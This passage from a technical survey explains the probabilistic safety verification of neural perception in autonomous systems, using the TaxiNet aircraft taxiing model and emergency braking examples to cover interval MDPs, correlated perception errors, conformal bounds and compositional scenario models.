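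The checker repeats this calculation for every state and step, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The resulting interval may be wider than FACT's, because an interval MDP allows the error rates to change from one visit to the next, while FACT uses a single set of error rates for the whole run. An interval MDP also allows different heading error rates at different positions, even if they come from the same row of the heading table.

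Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, use interval MDPs to address uncertainty from both the sampling error described above and the variation of the network's error rate inside a cell. They call a model conservative if its lowest probability of staying safe is no higher than the real system's. An engineer using a model that is not conservative could approve a system that is less safe than required.

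Most earlier models leave out at least one of these uncertainties. Badithela and colleagues, for example, treated their measured rates as exact. Their detector recognised 31 of the 152 nearest pedestrians, which gives a 95% interval of about 14% to 28% for the recognition rate, even if each pedestrian counts as an independent sample.

### Intervals that also cover variation inside a cell

Cleaveland and colleagues apply their method to an automatic emergency braking system. A car approaches an obstacle, and at each step a detector either reports the obstacle or misses it. Since there are only two possible readings, each cell needs only one interval, for the probability of detection.

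*Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2021), an earlier study from the same group, describes a braking system of this kind. When the detector reports the obstacle, the controller chooses no braking, light braking or maximum braking, based on the time left before a collision and a second warning measure. When the detector misses the obstacle, the car doesn't brake. In that study, the chance of detection depends on distance and recent detections. The 2025 method uses the current state and random noise but no detection history, so it does not represent a detector that tends to miss the same obstacle repeatedly.

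The researchers divide the model into two parts. The part for the controller and the car lists, for each possible reading, every cell that the car could reach from anywhere in its current cell, without assigning probabilities. The part for the camera and detector is an interval MDP built from images with known true states. They combine the two parts into a model of the whole loop, from which the checker computes the lowest probability of safety.

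Cleaveland and colleagues start building the detector's intervals by computing a Clopper–Pearson interval for each cell. They then use the union bound to make all the intervals hold simultaneously, dividing the total error level $\alpha$ by the number of cells. This widens each interval, but not by much. At the 95% level, an interval for 398 images with a rate of 25.4% extends about 4 percentage points to either side on its own, about 6 points if it must hold simultaneously with those of 14 other cells, and about 9 points with those of 999 others.

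These intervals cover the average detection rate in each cell. The car, however, may be at the position in the cell where detection is least reliable. To account for this, the researchers fit a logistic curve to the test data. As a function of distance $d$ alone, such a curve has the form

$$q(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bd)}},$$

where the data determine $a$ and $b$. The curve gives an estimate of how much the detection rate changes inside each cell, and the researchers widen the interval accordingly.

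A simple rule would be to extend the interval at both ends by the full change in the fitted rate across the cell. Suppose a detector finds the obstacle in 85% of the images taken at 20 to 30 metres, and the sampling interval runs from 81% to 88%. If the fitted curve falls from 90% to 80% over those 10 metres, the widened interval runs from 71% to 98%. The average lies between the lowest and highest rates in the cell, so the rate at any single distance is at most 10 percentage points from the average, as long as the curve correctly shows how much the rate varies across the cell.

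Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, if the model of the controller and the car includes every possible movement, the complete model is conservative with high probability. With $\psi$ for the safety requirement, the guarantee has the form

$$\Pr\bigl[P^{\min}_{\text{model}}(\psi)\le P_{\text{system}}(\psi)\bigr]\ge 1-\alpha .$$

The outer probability refers to the collection of the test data. With $\alpha = 0.05$, at most one test set in twenty would lead to a model that overstates safety. The outer probability is separate from the safety probability, so an engineer has to quote both, as in "a probability of at least 0.9 of avoiding a collision, with 95% confidence". *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), the version for the Allerton Conference, describes the confidence level as user-specified.

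The fitted curve is the weak point of the guarantee. If the true detection rate changes more sharply inside a cell than the curve does, the widened interval may still miss it. A logistic curve that depends only on distance must rise or fall throughout, so it could not represent a detector that works best at medium distance and worse when an obstacle is very far away or so close that it fills the image. An engineer can look for such problems by splitting a cell and comparing the measured rates in its parts, but this again requires enough images in each part.

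### The emergency braking experiments

The researchers tested the method with two detectors. One was synthetic, with a formula generating its detections and misses. The other was YOLO11, an object-detection neural network, which processed images from the driving simulator CARLA. In both cases, the researchers compared the model's safety estimates with the simulated system's behavior.

Cleaveland and colleagues report that their interval models were conservative in these experiments, while the simpler models they used for comparison were not. The test with YOLO11 is the more demanding one because the detections come from a real network, so their rate may not follow a logistic curve. But the images still come from a simulator, and checking a few settings cannot confirm that the curve is accurate everywhere.

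A conservative model is also not necessarily useful. A model that always gave 0 as the lower limit on the safety probability would pass every test of conservatism. If the lower limit is far below the true probability, an engineer may reject a safe braking system. The researchers also examined how their method's settings affect the safety estimates.

### Choosing a cell size for the available data

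Smaller cells reduce the variation inside each cell, but they also leave fewer images to measure its average. An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose an engineer has 400 images spread evenly over distances from 20 to 30 metres, and the detection rate falls steadily from 90% to 80%. With the simple widening rule, and without the union bound, the intervals have these approximate widths:

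| Cell width | Images per cell | Width from sampling | Width from variation | Total width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 400 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 5 m | 200 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 m | 100 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 1 m | 40 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 m | 20 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

The total is smallest for cells about 3 metres wide. In general, for cells of width $w$, the total width is approximately

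$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{w}} + Bw ,$$

where $A$ becomes smaller as the engineer collects more images and $B$ is larger if the detection rate changes quickly. The minimum is at $w = (A/2B)^{2/3}$. With ten times as many images, the best cell width falls by a factor of about 2.2, and so does the total width of the interval. If the engineer kept the 10-metre cell, ten times as many images would only narrow the interval from 0.27 to about 0.22, because most of its width comes from variation inside the cell.

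The published TaxiNet counts suggest that its position cells are too wide to treat the classification probabilities as constant within each cell. TaxiNet places an aircraft in the centre cell for 84% of the images taken there, 34% of those from the right cell and 24% of those from the far right cell. A smooth curve through these three averages falls from about 62% at the inner boundary of the right cell to 29% at its outer boundary. The sampling error for the right cell is only about ±1.6 percentage points, so the variation inside the cell is a far larger source of uncertainty.

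With the simple rule, the interval for reading an aircraft in the right cell as centred would be about 0.7 wide. The same formula gives a cell width of roughly 0.3 metres in this part of the taxiway, which would narrow the interval to about 0.17. Each cell would contain around 300 images. The engineer could keep the three reported positions that the controller distinguishes, because only the true positions need finer cells.

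At the edge of the taxiway, however, cells of that size would contain only about 60 images each, and the sampling error alone would be around ±11 percentage points. The engineer could use wider cells there or collect more images. To match the number of images in the right cell, the far right cell would need about 2,700 more, and the far left cell slightly more.

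## When perception errors are not independent

The confidence intervals in the previous section assume that test images are independent, and each reading in the taxiing chain is drawn independently of the previous one. Both assumptions are doubtful for a camera on a moving aircraft. If errors occur in runs, the true failure probability can be much higher than the computed one, or lower, depending on how many errors a failure requires.

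### Four assumptions in the taxiing model

The model contains four separate independence assumptions, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

| Assumption | Where it enters the model | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Test images are independent samples | counts in the confusion matrices, FACT's intervals | consecutive frames of one video |
| Position and heading errors are independent, given the true cell | separate commands for `cte_est` and `he_est` | both readings come from the same image |
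| Errors in successive rounds are independent, given the true cell | new readings in each round, with no record of earlier ones | shadows, glare, worn markings |
| The guard's repeated images are independent | the same 0.179 chance of rejection at every attempt | the same causes, within moments |

Păsăreanu and colleagues state their assumption that test images are independent. Neighbouring video frames are not, so the measured error rates are less certain than the number of images suggests. The emergency braking study by Cleaveland and colleagues has this problem. They collected 181,000 detector readings in the CARLA simulator, but from only 500 approaches to a stationary car. A distance cell 5 metres long contains about nine images from each approach, and the Clopper–Pearson formula treats them as independent trials.

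Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they treat position and heading separately. This separation matters because some pairs of states look alike to a camera. The line appears on the right side of the picture both when an aircraft is left of the line and pointing straight and when it is on the line and pointing left. This probably explains why, according to the joint tables, TaxiNet classified aircraft on the left and pointing straight as "centred and pointing left" more often than it classified them correctly.

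Successive rounds often share a cause of error. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) analyses a similar taxiing system at dusk on a wet runway, and lists invisible or obscured centreline markings among the causes that could take the aircraft too far from the line. Poor light can last for a whole trip, and an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second takes 8 seconds, or about five rounds of 1.6 seconds, to pass 40 metres of worn paint.

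The assumption about the guard is the most doubtful of the four. In the model, an attempt that follows nine rejections in a row is as likely to succeed as the first.

### How runs of errors change the risk

Suppose a network misreads 5% of images, and an error is followed by another error 80% of the time. To keep the overall rate at 5%, an error must follow a correct reading with probability

$$q = \frac{p\,(1-r)}{1-p} = \frac{0.05 \times 0.2}{0.95} \approx 0.0105,$$

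where $p$ is the error rate and $r$ is the chance that an error repeats. A confusion matrix cannot distinguish this network from one with independent errors, because both misread one image in twenty. The risks, however, are very different:

| What causes a failure | Independent errors | Errors that repeat 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| three errors in a row, starting at a given step | 0.000125 | 0.032 |
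| three errors in a row anywhere in 20 steps | 0.002 | 0.14 |
| a single error in 20 steps | 0.64 | 0.22 |

The first row compares 0.05³ with 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8. In the last row, the chance of 20 correct readings is 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 with independent errors, but 0.95 × 0.9895¹⁹ = 0.78 with repeating ones. Repeating errors come in runs that last five steps on average, and a new run starts at one step in 100, compared with one in 21 for independent errors. Clustering therefore makes failure less likely for a system that fails at the first error, but more likely for one that can recover from one or two errors.

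The taxiing loop is mostly a system of the second kind, since leaving the taxiway takes a wrong turn and two failed corrections. An error that keeps the same direction also shifts where the aircraft settles. Under the proportional steering rule from the first section, $\phi = -0.74p - 0.44\theta$, a network that always places the aircraft 1 metre too far right makes it settle 1 metre left of the line, which is harmless. A lasting heading error is worse. If the network always reads the heading as 10 degrees too far left, the two terms balance only when the aircraft is 0.44 × 10 / 0.74 = 5.9 metres to the right of the line, and it gets most of the way there within about 15 seconds. A lasting error of 13.5 degrees takes it to the 8-metre limit. Errors of the same size whose direction changed randomly with every image would largely cancel out.

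Runs of errors also make a test set less informative. If 1,000 consecutive frames follow the 5% and 80% pattern, they estimate the error rate only about as precisely as 118 independent images would, so the confidence interval should be almost three times as wide as one that assumes independence. If all of Boeing's images were related in this way, the sampling uncertainty in the probability of an excursion within three moves would grow from ±13% to nearly ±40%.

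The effect on the guard depends on M, the number of consecutive rejections that cause an abort. With M = 10, the probability of an abort in a given round is about 3 in 100 million if the images are independent, but 0.179 × 0.8⁹ = 0.024 if a rejected image is followed by another rejection 80% of the time. If the cause outlasts all ten attempts, the probability approaches 0.179. With M = 1, clustering instead raises the chance of completing 29 rounds without an abort from 0.3% to about 24%, because the rejections fall into fewer separate episodes.

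The very low abort rate that Păsăreanu and colleagues computed depends on a fresh image usually solving the problem. An abort is a handover to the pilot rather than an accident, and it is a sensible response to a long stretch of bad images.

### Evidence from driving

No published TaxiNet study appears to have measured how often an error in one image is followed by an error in the next. If Boeing's images come from videos and still have their time stamps, an engineer could count consecutive errors without collecting new data. For now, the nearest evidence comes from cars.

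Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how much the length of an error matters. They connected Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, to a driving simulator and replaced its sensors and perception with an error model. A simulated car followed another vehicle to a red light, and a two-state Markov chain determined when the car detected or missed that vehicle. They varied the share of time the vehicle was detected and the average time spent in each state (up to 10 seconds), and ran every combination at least 30 times.

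More frequent detection reduced collisions only until the car detected the vehicle ahead about 75% of the time. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. Even a car that rarely detected the vehicle could avoid hitting it if each gap was short.

A test with a jaywalking pedestrian gave the opposite result. The car detected the pedestrian in every frame, but its tracker sometimes failed to link the detections and treated the pedestrian as a new object. When this happened in nearly half of the frames, the software could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. Frequent brief interruptions were dangerous in this test, although the car coped with them in the vehicle-following test. The researchers set the error patterns by hand in both tests, so the results show that persistence matters but not how persistent real errors are.

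In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted the same kind of chain to data. They ran Apollo's perception software on the 1,000 scenes of the nuScenes data set, which has labels every half second, and compared the detected objects with the labelled ones. They grouped the objects by 30-degree sector and 10-metre ring around the car, and by four levels of visibility. For each combination, they estimated the probability of detecting an object after a detection and after a miss. If errors were independent, these two probabilities would be equal.

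Comparing them would be the most direct test of persistence, but the paper reports only overall detection rates, not the fitted transition probabilities. Its simulations compare sensors instead. In 500 runs with a jaywalking pedestrian, the camera-only car came within 1 metre of the pedestrian 99.2% of the time, while cars with a laser scanner never did. The researchers attribute the camera's failures to errors in the pedestrian's estimated position, because the camera detected the pedestrian about as often as the other sensors.

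In *The missing link* (2021), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues calculated what independent perception errors would imply for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Their detector uses a laser scanner at 10 frames per second. The car's tracker forgets a vehicle after the detector misses it nine times in a row, and five further misses interrupt braking long enough to cause a crash. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same scenario for a camera-based detector.

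The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames from uncrowded scenes. Salay and colleagues raised this to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. If misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is then about 1 in 87,000. Salay and colleagues consider the independence assumption reasonable for typical cars. For an unusual car, they expect one miss will probably be followed by misses in all later frames. Similarly, they treat errors due to rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, but errors due to a car's reflective surface as lasting.

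A few unusual cars would invalidate the result. If one car in a hundred were of a kind the detector always missed, the miss rate per frame would rise by only about one percentage point, but the probability of 14 misses would be at least 1%, more than 800 times the value under independence. This example is hypothetical, and the researchers' expectation about unusual cars is a judgement, not a measurement. The driving studies give good reasons to expect persistent errors, but they do not provide a repeat rate that an engineer could put into the taxiing model.

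### Adding memory to the chain

A Markov chain can represent errors that persist if its states include what persists. The simplest addition is a variable for whether the last reading was wrong. For the example above, it changes as follows:

| Last reading | Next reading correct | Next reading wrong |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.9895 | 0.0105 |
| wrong | 0.2 | 0.8 |

For taxiing, the variable would also need to record the direction of the error. With three values for heading ("correct", "too far left" and "too far right"), the 15 safe states become 45, which is still a tiny model. The earlier braking study by Cleaveland's group used this kind of memory by making the chance of detection depend on recent detections. The difficulty is getting the data, because each row of the confusion matrix splits into three and the images must be in their original order.

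An alternative is a variable for the cause, such as worn paint, which the controller cannot observe. Unlike a record of the last error, it lets the disturbance continue through an occasional correct reading. In an invented version of the taxiing chain, a disturbance affects 30% of the images and pushes the heading readings to the left:

| True heading | Disturbed: read as straight, left, right | Undisturbed: read as straight, left, right |
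|---|---|---|
| straight | 0, 1, 0 | 0.964, 0.006, 0.030 |
| pointing left | 0, 1, 0 | 0.062, 0.938, 0 |
| pointing right | 0.643, 0.357, 0 | 0.263, 0, 0.737 |

Averaging the two sets of readings with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gives exactly the published heading table, so Boeing's counts are compatible with this disturbance as well as with none. In PRISM, the new variable `w` can change at the start of each round, where the basic model has an idle step:

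`[] w=1 & pc=0 -> 0.8:(w'=1)&(pc'=1) + 0.2:(w'=0)&(pc'=1);`

`[] w=0 & pc=0 -> 0.914:(w'=0)&(pc'=1) + 0.086:(w'=1)&(pc'=1);`

The commands for the heading readings then also check `w`, while the controller's commands stay the same. The result depends on how long the disturbance lasts:

| Duration of the disturbance | Failure of either kind within 3 moves | Within 29 moves |
|---|---|---|
| drawn again in every round, as in the published chain | 0.026 | 0.468 |
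| the whole run | 0.095 | about 0.33 |

Over three moves, a lasting disturbance makes failure more than three times as likely, because the error that causes the wrong turn also prevents the correction. The probability of leaving the taxiway rises even more, from 0.009 to about 0.05. If the disturbance has an 80% chance of continuing, as in the code, the total for three moves is 0.072.

Over 29 moves, a disturbance that lasts for the whole run gives a lower probability of failure than the published chain does. Nearly all of the disturbed runs fail, but they are only 30% of the total, and about 5% of the others fail. In the published chain, every aircraft eventually meets bad images. The same confusion matrix can therefore understate the risk of a short leg and overstate the risk of a long one.

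If nobody knows how long disturbances last, the engineer can compute the result for a range of durations and report the highest. Interval MDPs also offer some protection, because the checker may choose the worst error rate in every round. But each interval has to include the error rate under the disturbance, so in this example the chance of reading a straight aircraft as pointing left would have to range from 0.006 to 1, and the resulting bound would be close to useless. The intervals of Cleaveland and colleagues are narrower because they do not have to cover lasting errors.

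None of these additions corrects the separate treatment of position and heading; that correction requires a joint table. An engineer could combine the two repairs by building one joint table for disturbed images and another for undisturbed ones, if there are enough images of each kind.

### Sampling whole runs

An engineer can avoid modelling the dependence between perception errors by running the complete loop of camera, network and aircraft many times and counting failures. Errors within a run can then depend on one another in any way, as long as the runs are independent. Cleaveland and colleagues did this in the CARLA simulator with a car that started 50 metres from an obstacle at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of 500 runs, which gives a 95% interval of 62% to 70% for the crash probability.

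Counting works well for a failure this common but takes many runs for a rare one. About 3,000 runs without a failure are needed to show that the probability is below 0.1%. Changing the controller also means repeating the runs, whereas a perception table can be reused with a new controller.

Simulated runs contain only the dependence between errors that the simulator reproduces. *SAVER* samples complete 100-metre taxi runs, but it disturbs the images by adding Gaussian noise to each pixel. Such noise normally changes with every image, so it cannot represent a worn marking that stays in view for several seconds.

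### Error bounds that hold for a whole run

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (December 2025), Geng, Waite and colleagues use recorded runs to bound perception errors, then work out where the vehicle can go. Their starting point is that these errors are often much larger in some states than in others. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that uses past errors to set a limit for future ones. It requires only that the past and future cases are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information.

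Images within a run do not meet this condition, but separate runs can. The researchers therefore divide the states into regions and give each run one score per region, namely the largest perception error that occurred there. They sort the scores from $n$ runs and take the one with rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha_i) \rceil$$

as the limit $\eta_i$ for region $i$. With probability at least $1-\alpha_i$, a new run will not exceed this limit at any step it spends in the region. It makes no difference whether large errors in a run are scattered or consecutive, because only the largest one counts. The union bound then combines the regions. If the $\alpha_i$ add up to 0.05, all the limits hold throughout a new run with probability at least 0.95.

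Applying the union bound to time steps instead would require far more data. The researchers tested their method on a simulated car that uses camera images to climb a hill in 90 steps, with 1,500 runs for setting the limits. Dividing the 5% error level equally among the 90 steps gives a rank of 1,501, one more than the number of runs, so there would be no finite limit. Dividing it equally among three regions gives a rank of 1,476.

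In the final step, a program computes every position that the car could reach if its errors stay within the limits. This covers the worst sequence of errors, even if the same large error occurs at every step. If none of these positions is unsafe, the car is safe with probability at least 0.95.

Geng and colleagues blurred the camera images to make perception harder and checked the limits on 2,000 further runs. The limits held for 94.7% to 96.1% of the runs, depending on the regions, close to the 95% target. With seven regions, the sets of reachable positions were about 21% smaller in total than with the best version of an earlier method that sets limits by time step. The computation took 256 hours instead of 48, because the program follows a separate branch whenever the reachable positions extend over several regions.

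The method assumes that whole runs, rather than the steps within them, are independent. It also assumes that recorded runs come from the same distribution as future runs, with the same controller and the same mix of starting positions. A new controller would lead the vehicle through different states and could change the pattern of errors, so the engineer would have to record new runs. Runs recorded on a single sunny afternoon would also violate the assumption if the vehicle will operate at night too.

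For TaxiNet as it stood in 2023, the limits would probably be too wide to prove anything. When the aircraft was pointing right, TaxiNet misclassified more than one in ten images as pointing left, an error of over 23 degrees. The program would have to allow for an error of that size in every image taken at such headings, and under the proportional steering rule a lasting error of 13.5 degrees is enough to take the aircraft to the edge of the taxiway.

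## Separate models for bright and dark taxiways

Lighting is a persistent cause of perception errors and, unlike a hidden disturbance, is visible in the test images. Păsăreanu and colleagues assumed that the mix of images stays constant, and left combining different conditions to future work. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* takes up that work by dividing Boeing's images into a bright set and a dark set and building a separate Markov chain from each. TaxiNet put the heading in the correct cell for 91.25% of the bright images, but for only 53.87% of the dark ones. Since the accuracy over all images was 69.99%, about 57% of them must have been dark.

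### What TaxiNet gets wrong in the dark

Each chain uses one of the joint tables of position and heading mentioned earlier. These are the counts that the paper prints for three of the true states:

| True state | Light | Read as centred, straight | Centred, pointing left | Centred, pointing right | Left, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| centred, straight | bright | 964 | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| centred, straight | dark | 499 | 621 | 14 | 13 |
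| centred, pointing right | bright | 3 | 1 | 258 | 0 |
| centred, pointing right | dark | 188 | 23 | 84 | 0 |
| left, straight | bright | 45 | 39 | 3 | 475 |
| left, straight | dark | 203 | 765 | 1 | 125 |

In the dark, TaxiNet classifies a centred, straight aircraft as pointing left more often than it classifies it correctly. The controller responds by turning right, which takes the aircraft into the right-hand cell, pointing right. The aircraft can recover only if TaxiNet detects the new heading, and the counts for centred aircraft suggest that it often fails to. Among dark images of centred aircraft pointing right, TaxiNet classified 188 as straight and only 84 correctly. It classified another 23 as pointing left, which makes the controller turn the aircraft further right and immediately past the heading limit. In bright light, TaxiNet made that mistake on only one image.

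In the dark, when an aircraft was left of the line and pointing straight, TaxiNet reported it as centred and pointing left six times as often as it reported the true state. The error does no harm in this case, since a right turn is correct for both states.

### Summarising a stretch of taxiing

The paper defines a scenario as a lighting condition and a number of steps. For taxiing, the researchers used stretches of 20 steps. At the earlier estimate of 1.6 seconds per step, each lasts about 32 seconds and covers 160 metres.

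Each lighting condition has a transition matrix $P$ with 16 rows, one for each of the fifteen safe states and one for failure. Raising it to the power 20 gives the probabilities for a whole stretch, which the researchers split into blocks:

$$P^{20} = \begin{pmatrix} A & b \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The summary of the scenario is the pair $(A, b)$. As in the earlier discussion of long trips, for each starting state, $b$ holds the probability of failure and $A$ holds the probabilities of ending in each safe state. If the row vector $x$ gives the probabilities of the starting states, the aircraft fails with probability $x \cdot b$, and $xA$ gives the probabilities of ending in each safe state.

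Two stretches in a row have the summary

$$\bigl(A_1A_2,\; b_1 + A_1 b_2\bigr),$$

which is what ordinary multiplication of the two block matrices gives. The order matters, because the first stretch determines where the aircraft is when the light changes.

The paper illustrates this with a system that has only two safe states:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

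From state 1, the system fails within one stretch with probability 0.2, and within two stretches with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. From state 2, the probability of failing within two stretches is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.21.

### Failure probabilities over two stretches

The researchers computed the worst-case probability of failure over 40 steps under two assumptions about the starting state. The first is that the aircraft is centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9, and the second is that it is in one of the three middle position cells, with any heading, with a probability of at least 0.9. The worst case is taken over starting states, not over lighting conditions, so the remaining probability of up to 0.1 may fall on the least favourable state.

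| Light in the first and second stretch | Starts centred and straight | Starts in the middle three cells |
|---|---|---|
| bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.099 |
| bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.371 |
| dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.570 |
| dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.694 |
| pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 |

These probabilities include both excessive deviation from the centre line and any heading more than 35 degrees from it, so they are not probabilities of leaving the taxiway. The paper's main text describes an error only as excessive deviation, but its appendix includes heading failures in the error state too. The paper does not report the two kinds of failure separately here. In the single-table chain, heading failures were more common.

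A figure in the paper gives the failure probability from each starting state, for two bright stretches and for one dark one:

| Starting position | Two bright stretches: pointing left, straight, right | One dark stretch: pointing left, straight, right |
|---|---|---|
| far left | 0.214, 0.085, 0.084 | 0.330, 0.265, 0.400 |
| left | 0.085, 0.009, 0.010 | 0.283, 0.289, 0.329 |
| centre | 0.009, 0.009, 0.012 | 0.288, 0.301, 0.339 |
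| right | 0.012, 0.013, 0.080 | 0.310, 0.322, 0.523 |
| far right | 0.080, 0.080, 0.221 | 0.512, 0.520, 0.829 |

An aircraft that starts centred and straight fails with probability 0.009 over two bright stretches. The published failure probability of 0.030 is 0.9 × 0.009 + 0.1 × 0.221, so nearly three quarters of it comes from the 10% chance of starting at the far right, pointing right. In the dark, an aircraft that starts centred and straight fails with probability 0.301 in half as many steps, an average of about 1.8% per step, compared with about 0.02% in bright light.

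The starting condition also explains most of the difference between the two mixed sequences. When the aircraft starts centred and straight, both sequences have a failure probability of a little over 0.3, nearly all of it from the dark stretch. An aircraft that starts at the far right, pointing right, usually recovers if the first stretch is bright, but fails with probability 0.829 if the first stretch is dark.

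In the dark, the aircraft is safest when it starts in the far left cell, pointing straight. This is probably because TaxiNet's errors in the dark steer it to the right, and starting on the far left leaves the most room to drift that way.

### What pooling hides

The pooled chain, used earlier as a comparison for the single-table model, picks the lighting at random at every step, in the proportions found in the test set, so an aircraft may taxi in daylight for one step and at dusk for the next. Its failure probability is 0.307, ten times that for two bright stretches and a little over half that for two dark ones. A reader couldn't tell from this number alone that keeping the aircraft to bright conditions removes about nine tenths of the modelled risk.

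The pooled figure is closer to an average over many trips. If 57% of trips were entirely dark and the rest entirely bright, the average failure probability would be 0.57 × 0.551 + 0.43 × 0.030, or about 0.33. But an airport may have a different mix of light from Boeing's test set. If one trip in ten were dark, the average would be about 0.08. An engineer can recalculate the average for any mix from separate tables, but not from the pooled chain, because every row already combines dark and bright images in the test set's proportions.

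### Which starting positions keep the risk below a limit

An engineer may want to set the acceptable risk first and then find out where the aircraft may start. With the summary, this requires no further search. For a limit $\varepsilon$, the acceptable starting distributions are exactly those with

$$x \cdot b \le \varepsilon .$$

For two bright stretches and a limit of 0.05, seven of the fifteen states are acceptable when the starting state is known for certain. These are all three headings in the centre cell, and the two headings in each neighbouring cell that do not point away from the line. Some probabilistic mixtures that include worse states are also acceptable. For example, the aircraft could have up to about a 19% chance of starting at the far right, pointing right, if it otherwise starts centred and straight.

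In the dark, no starting state meets a limit of 0.05, or even 0.26, for a single stretch. Requiring the aircraft to be well aligned before it enters a dark part of the taxiway would therefore help only a little.

The worst-case figures in the previous tables come from the opposite calculation, in which the engineer fixes the condition on the start and finds the largest $x \cdot b$. Because the condition and the risk are linear in $x$, this is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. A solver found all the worst-case values in under 0.2 seconds.

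### A limit for any order of light and dark

Often nobody knows in advance when clouds will arrive or how long a trip will take. The earlier rule for long trips, which limits the failure probability over $k$ legs to $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$, still applies if its set of starting distributions meets two conditions in both bright and dark stretches. From every distribution in the set, the probability of failure on the next leg must be at most $\varepsilon$, and the leg must lead back to a distribution in the set.

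To find such a set, the researchers choose a value of $\varepsilon$ and take all distributions that meet this limit in both kinds of light. They then use Z3, a program that decides whether constraints have a solution, to search for a distribution that starts in the set and ends outside it. If one exists, they try a higher $\varepsilon$.

The paper's two-state example contains an error that shows why the check must be done carefully, though the error does not affect the rule. The example's condition is that neither state has a starting probability above 0.7, and the paper reports that Z3 confirmed a limit of 0.15 on the probability of failure per stretch. But a system that starts in state 1 with probability 0.7 fails with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. Over two stretches, it fails with probability 0.301, which exceeds the upper limit of 0.278 that the rule gives with $\varepsilon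 = 0.15$. With $\varepsilon = 0.17$, the rule gives a correct limit of 0.311. The printed limit of 0.15 would be right under the stricter condition that the probability of state 1 is at most 0.5.

For TaxiNet, the researchers found a suitable set with $\varepsilon = 0.306$. The limit rises quickly with the number of stretches:

| Stretches, $k$ | Steps | Approximate time | Upper limit on the failure probability |
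|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 32 seconds | 0.306 |
| 2 | 40 | 64 seconds | 1 − 0.694² = 0.518 |
| 5 | 100 | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 1 − 0.694⁵ = 0.839 |

The limit for two stretches is lower than the 0.551 for two dark stretches in the earlier table, because the rule covers fewer starting distributions. The earlier table allows a 10% chance of starting at the far right, pointing right. With that 10% chance, the aircraft would fail in the first dark stretch with probability 0.9 × 0.301 + 0.1 × 0.829 = 0.354, which is above 0.306. If the aircraft otherwise starts centred and straight, the rule allows less than a 1% chance of starting in that state.

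For an aircraft that stays in the dark, the rule's limit of 0.518 is only slightly above the failure probability, which is about 0.51 over two stretches from a centred and straight start. The limit is far too high for an aircraft that stays in bright light, where the chain gives a failure probability of 0.009. A rule that covers any order of bright and dark stretches has to allow for darkness in every stretch, so TaxiNet's performance in the dark determines the limit.

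The rule works for bright stretches alone with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which limits the failure probability to 0.049 over five stretches and 0.47 over 64, or about 34 minutes of taxiing. For dark stretches alone, the researchers' search failed at $\varepsilon = 0.27$, 0.28, 0.29 and 0.30. Some starting states meet those limits, but the aircraft that get through a dark stretch without failing are spread over worse states and no longer meet them. At 0.26 and below, no starting distribution meets the limit, so the check succeeds trivially and its guarantee covers no cases.

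The researchers also applied the method to a simulated F1Tenth car, a model racing car that senses the track with LiDAR (laser ranging) instead of a camera. The scenarios are left turns, right turns and straight segments. The limit per segment is $\varepsilon = 0.74$ for tracks with any mix of the three, and 0.13 for tracks without left turns.

### Run times compared with plain PRISM

The researchers used PRISM to build the summaries. For each lighting condition, this takes 240 queries: one for each pair of starting and final states, and one for the failure probability from each starting state. This one-time cost pays off for long trips, as mentioned earlier, but not for short ones. On a laptop with a 2-gigahertz processor, the times were:

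| Task | Summaries | Plain PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| two bright stretches | 79.56 s | 7.03 s |
| 64 bright stretches | 79.56 s | 481.69 s |

For two stretches, plain PRISM is eleven times as fast as using the summaries. If its run time grows evenly between the two measurements, the summaries save time from about twelve stretches. They save more if the engineer wants to compare orders of light and dark, because the same two summaries cover all 32 possible orders of five stretches. PRISM's parametric mode, which keeps the starting state as a symbol, took 6.9 seconds for one bright stretch and ran out of memory for two, at the default limit of 1 gigabyte.

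Most of these times come from running hundreds of separate queries, since multiplying matrices with 16 rows takes a computer a fraction of a second, even for 64 stretches. The advantage of the summaries would matter more for a model with thousands of states.

### Joining scenarios in simulation

In the taxiing model, the join between two stretches is exact, because $A$ records the probability of every state at the moment the light changes. In a continuous system, the state at the join is harder to reproduce. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) measured the error this causes for a simulated car. They ran a neural driving controller 1,000 times on each of four road pieces (a straight, a curve, an intersection and a roundabout) and combined the results into estimates for longer routes. To join the pieces,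 they gave more weight to runs that began in states where the previous piece was likely to end.

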